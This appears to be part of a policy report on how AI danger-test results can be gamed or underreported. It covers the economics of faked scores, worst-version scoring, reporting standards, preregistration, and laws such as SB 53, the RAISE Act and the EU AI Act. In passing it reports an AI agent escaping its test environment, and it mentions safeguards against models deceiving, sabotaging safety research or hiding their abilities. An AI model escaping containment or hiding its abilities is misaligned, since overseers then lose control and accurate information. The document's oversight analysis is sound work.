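A cutoff of 70 works better. A car that deserves 59 would need 11 faked points, which cost more than the approval is worth, so its manufacturer doesn't fake them. A car that deserves 65 needs only five, and its manufacturer pays for them. (At exactly 60, the manufacturer gains nothing either way, and by assumption he fakes the points.) Every good car passes and every bad one fails, although a car that deserves 60 to 69 would wrongly fail if its manufacturer reported honestly. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification,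 because faking by manufacturers of good cars helps the regulator tell good cars from bad ones.

If faking is cheaper, even the highest possible cutoff doesn't prevent it. Suppose each faked point costs 0.2. A car that deserves 55 can reach 100 for 9, which leaves a profit of 1 from an approval worth 10. The best test requires a score of 100 for certain approval, but also approves cars that honestly score 55 in 10 percent of cases. That chance is worth 1 to the manufacturer, the same as the profit from faking, so he has no reason to fake. The test then approves one in ten of these dirty cars instead of all of them.

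When faking costs even less, the best test also has to reject some good cars. When faking costs nothing, the test gives no information, and the regulator can only approve every car or none, based on what it believed beforehand. The only remedy is for the regulator to detect how much a manufacturer has faked and mark the result down accordingly.

A false pass on most danger tests costs a developer almost nothing extra, because a weak test costs no more than a thorough one. A stricter threshold therefore gives little protection. If leaving out a tool lowers the success rate from 66 percent to below 4, an added margin of five or ten points won't catch it. A regulator would have to check how hard the testers tried by reading transcripts, reviewing a list of the tools used or attempting the test itself.

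A cutoff of 70 also hurts honest manufacturers, because one who refuses to fake results loses approval for a car that deserves a 65. Few regulators could defend approving dirty cars by lottery, either. The model also assumes that everyone finds faking equally costly and that the regulator knows the cost. Perez-Richet and Skreta point to related work by Frankel and Kartik and by Ball in which some people can game a score more easily than others, so the score partly measures that skill. The practical lesson is only that a cutoff that would be right for honest results may be too lenient once people respond to it.

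### Scoring by the worst version

In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) seek a guarantee about true harm that holds however the audited company behaves. They study platforms that recommend posts and videos, which British and European regulators increasingly judge by a measured score for harmful content. A platform can lower its score by showing a differently captioned or worded version of the same harmful post that the detection software rates as milder.

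Their remedy is to sort equivalent versions into groups before the audit and give every version the highest score that any member of its group received. Swapping one version for another then changes nothing. If H is the true share of harmful recommendations and M is the platform's average score under this rule, they prove that

H ≤ M/α + η

The auditor finds α by taking the top score in each harmful group and picking the lowest of them. η is an upper limit on the share of recommendations the auditor has labelled wrongly. When α is 0.85 and the labels are perfect, at most 23.5 percent of the recommendations are harmful on a platform that scores 0.20.

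Burnat and Davidson tested the rule on an invented catalogue in which a simulated platform chose the most profitable mix that would pass the audit. With ordinary scoring and a limit of 0.10, the platform recommended only harmful content and still passed. Under the new scoring, it recommended no harmful content at that limit, and 7.4 percent of its recommendations were harmful at a limit of 0.20. Its measure of profit also fell from 0.82 to 0.67.

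The guarantee needs strong assumptions. The auditor must list all the versions and group them correctly in advance, and the platform must be unable to invent new ones, tamper with the detection software or negotiate over the protocol. Labels that are accurate on average aren't enough, because a platform can concentrate on the few posts that the auditor got wrong. If the software barely recognises one kind of harm, so that α is 0.05, a score of 0.20 only limits harmful recommendations to less than 400 percent of the total, which rules nothing out. Burnat and Davidson leave out sampling error and haven't tried the rule on a real platform.

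A similar rule for danger tests would count a model's most dangerous result across an agreed list of set-ups. If GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI games had come from a danger test, the rule would use 99.9 percent rather than 62.7 percent. The mathematical guarantee wouldn't apply, because nobody can list every set-up that an attacker might try. But the rule would remove any advantage in reporting the weaker of two known results.

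### Reporting standards and advance registration

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, initially in chemistry and biology. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published it in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Developers who follow it explain which threat a test is relevant to, how the test was built and scored, how they tried to bring out the model's abilities, how well the model and a comparison group did, and how the results affected their conclusion. A three-page template makes missing answers easy to see.

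Several of the gaps in the 2025 system cards would have shown up as blanks in the STREAM template. OpenAI didn't say what result would have changed its mind about o3, and Google DeepMind gave no human scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro's multiple-choice tests. A reader who knew the template had a place for these would have noticed the omissions sooner. But STREAM is voluntary, and nobody checks the answers. A developer can fill in every line accurately for a weak test, and leaving out a test altogether creates no blank.

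Registering tests in advance makes it easier to notice when one goes unreported. Medical researchers have to enter many drug trials in a public register before they start, including the outcome they will use to judge the treatment. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They found a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials published before registration began in 2000, but in only two of the 25 published afterwards. Other things changed over those decades, but we would expect this drop if researchers had previously been choosing which outcome to emphasise.

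AI developers are not required to use any comparable register. If Chatbot Arena had required companies to register every version publicly, readers could have seen how many versions Meta tried before Llama 4. A public register of danger tests would also show whether a threshold changed after testing began. Developers could keep sensitive plans confidential by depositing only a digital fingerprint of each plan. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the plan's contents, but it no longer matches if anyone changes the plan.

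Registration is easier to evade in AI than in medicine because an AI developer can try its model on the tasks in an afternoon, then register a version of the test that it knows the model will pass. A drug company can't secretly run a trial with thousands of patients beforehand. An outsider can prevent some of this evasion by withholding the final questions from the developer. Registration also doesn't make a weak test any stronger.

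### What the law requires

California's SB 53 was among the first American laws to make a developer's own safety framework binding. It applies to "frontier developers", those that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" ones, whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that covers its danger thresholds. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments under the framework, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It may remove sensitive passages from these documents, but must explain why as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

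The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident, so the law doesn't cover an inflated coding score. A false statement isn't a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

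SB 53 leaves considerable room for a false pass. It doesn't specify how hard a developer must try to bring out a dangerous ability or how many attempts it must report. A developer can change a threshold as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days, so the explanation may come after the release. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) recounts that an earlier bill, SB 1047, included outside audits, but the governor vetoed it and SB 53 dropped them. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thought audits could return under the next governor.

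New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The bill that became the amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) copies California's definitions and most of its wording on test summaries. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The final law keeps the ban on false statements (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

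The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must evaluate these models, try to make them misbehave, and document the results. The European Commission can demand information and access to the model, and can run its own evaluation. SB 53 provides no such way to catch weak elicitation.

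| Law | In force | Who is covered | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those with revenue over $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | 1 January 2027 | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
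| AI Act, European Union | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

The Californian figure comes from National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), which adds that only the Attorney General can seek the penalty. New York's amendment cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The European maximum also applies to a provider that gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when asked.

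### What the fines do to the incentive

Whether misreporting is profitable depends heavily on the size of the fine. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would gain $50 million by releasing a model a month early, and that a false pass costs nothing to produce. Under SB 53, the fine for one violation is at most $1 million, so the break-even chance of detection is 50/(50 + 1), or about 98 percent, and misreporting is profitable unless the developer is almost certain to be caught. A fine of 3 percent of revenue, or $600 million, would lower the break-even chance to 50/(50 + 600), or about 8 percent.

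If the developer keeps the $50 million after being caught, a $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. The European fine would still deter it if the chance of detection were above 50/600, or about 8.3 percent.

A California court might count several violations, and a developer caught lying would also lose customers and staff and face other lawsuits. These losses could easily exceed the fine. But authorities seldom impose the maximum, and the good-faith exception makes weak elicitation hard to punish. A developer that never tested its model thoroughly can say it sincerely believed the model was safe, and the state would have to show that the developer's statement was unreasonable.

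SB 53 is also weak at detecting false reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will rely on press reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group wanted a stronger federal law, but its description fits the text of SB 53, under which California reads what developers send it but doesn't repeat their tests.

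### Protecting employees who speak up

Since so much depends on tips, SB 53's protection for employees may do more against a false pass than its fines. An employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or that the company has broken SB 53. An engineer who knows a published test summary is false can use the second ground, which doesn't require showing that anyone is in danger.

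Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report. According to PolicyRisk, they must update the person who made the report monthly and brief the company's officers and directors quarterly. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that her report probably contributed to it, the company has to prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions. Courts can order the company to stop retaliating and may award her legal fees, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains.

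SB 53's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on the product team who notices a dropped result may not qualify. It does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October had a dispute with the company about contacts with outsiders, and SB 53 does not cover a conversation with METR. Whether the law protects anything else they did depends on facts that neither side has published.

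### Complaints and enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

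OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, it said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said the safety report had clarified what it meant. The model had not shown such autonomy on "proxy evaluations", and the company's internal experts had confirmed this.

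Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release and couldn't rule out autonomy when its previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI itself says it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

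The dispute is about what the threshold meant and whether substitute tests could show that the model was below it. Nobody in the dispute accuses OpenAI of changing a score. The good-faith exception might excuse OpenAI's statements about its compliance, but it doesn't cover the separate duty to follow the framework. Because developers write their own frameworks, a ruling against OpenAI could lead them to make fewer precise promises to avoid similar accusations.

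The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No one has publicly confirmed that the Midas Project's accusation led to a formal case, and California doesn't appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 so far.

Other states have used more general powers. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company hid serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The allegations mostly concern harm to users, including children, not the results of danger tests. In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published a letter in which several states criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated before an agent escaped from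 it.

The Florida case relies partly on an ordinary consumer-protection law, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). This is much less than SB 53's $1 million, but the penalties could add up for a product with many customers. If a court counted each of 100,000 misled customers as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1 billion.
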